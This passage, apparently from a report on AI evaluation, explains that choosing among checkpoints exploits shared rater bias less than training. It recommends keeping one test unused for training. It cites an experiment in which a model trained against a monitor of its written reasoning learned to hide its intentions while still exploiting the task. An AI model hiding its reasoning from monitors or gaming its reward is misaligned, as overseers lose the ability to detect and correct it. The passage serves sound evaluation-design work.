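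Fresh ratings don't correct a bias that all raters share, but choosing a checkpoint exploits such a bias far less than training does. A choice among four checkpoints passes at most two bits of information from the ratings to the final policy, whereas training may use scores for millions of responses. The bias is exploited more if developers repeat the choice over many runs or add the monitoring signal to the reward. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model using a monitor of its written reasoning. The model learned to hide its intentions from the monitor but kept exploiting the task. Developers should therefore keep at least one test that they never use for training or for choosing checkpoints.
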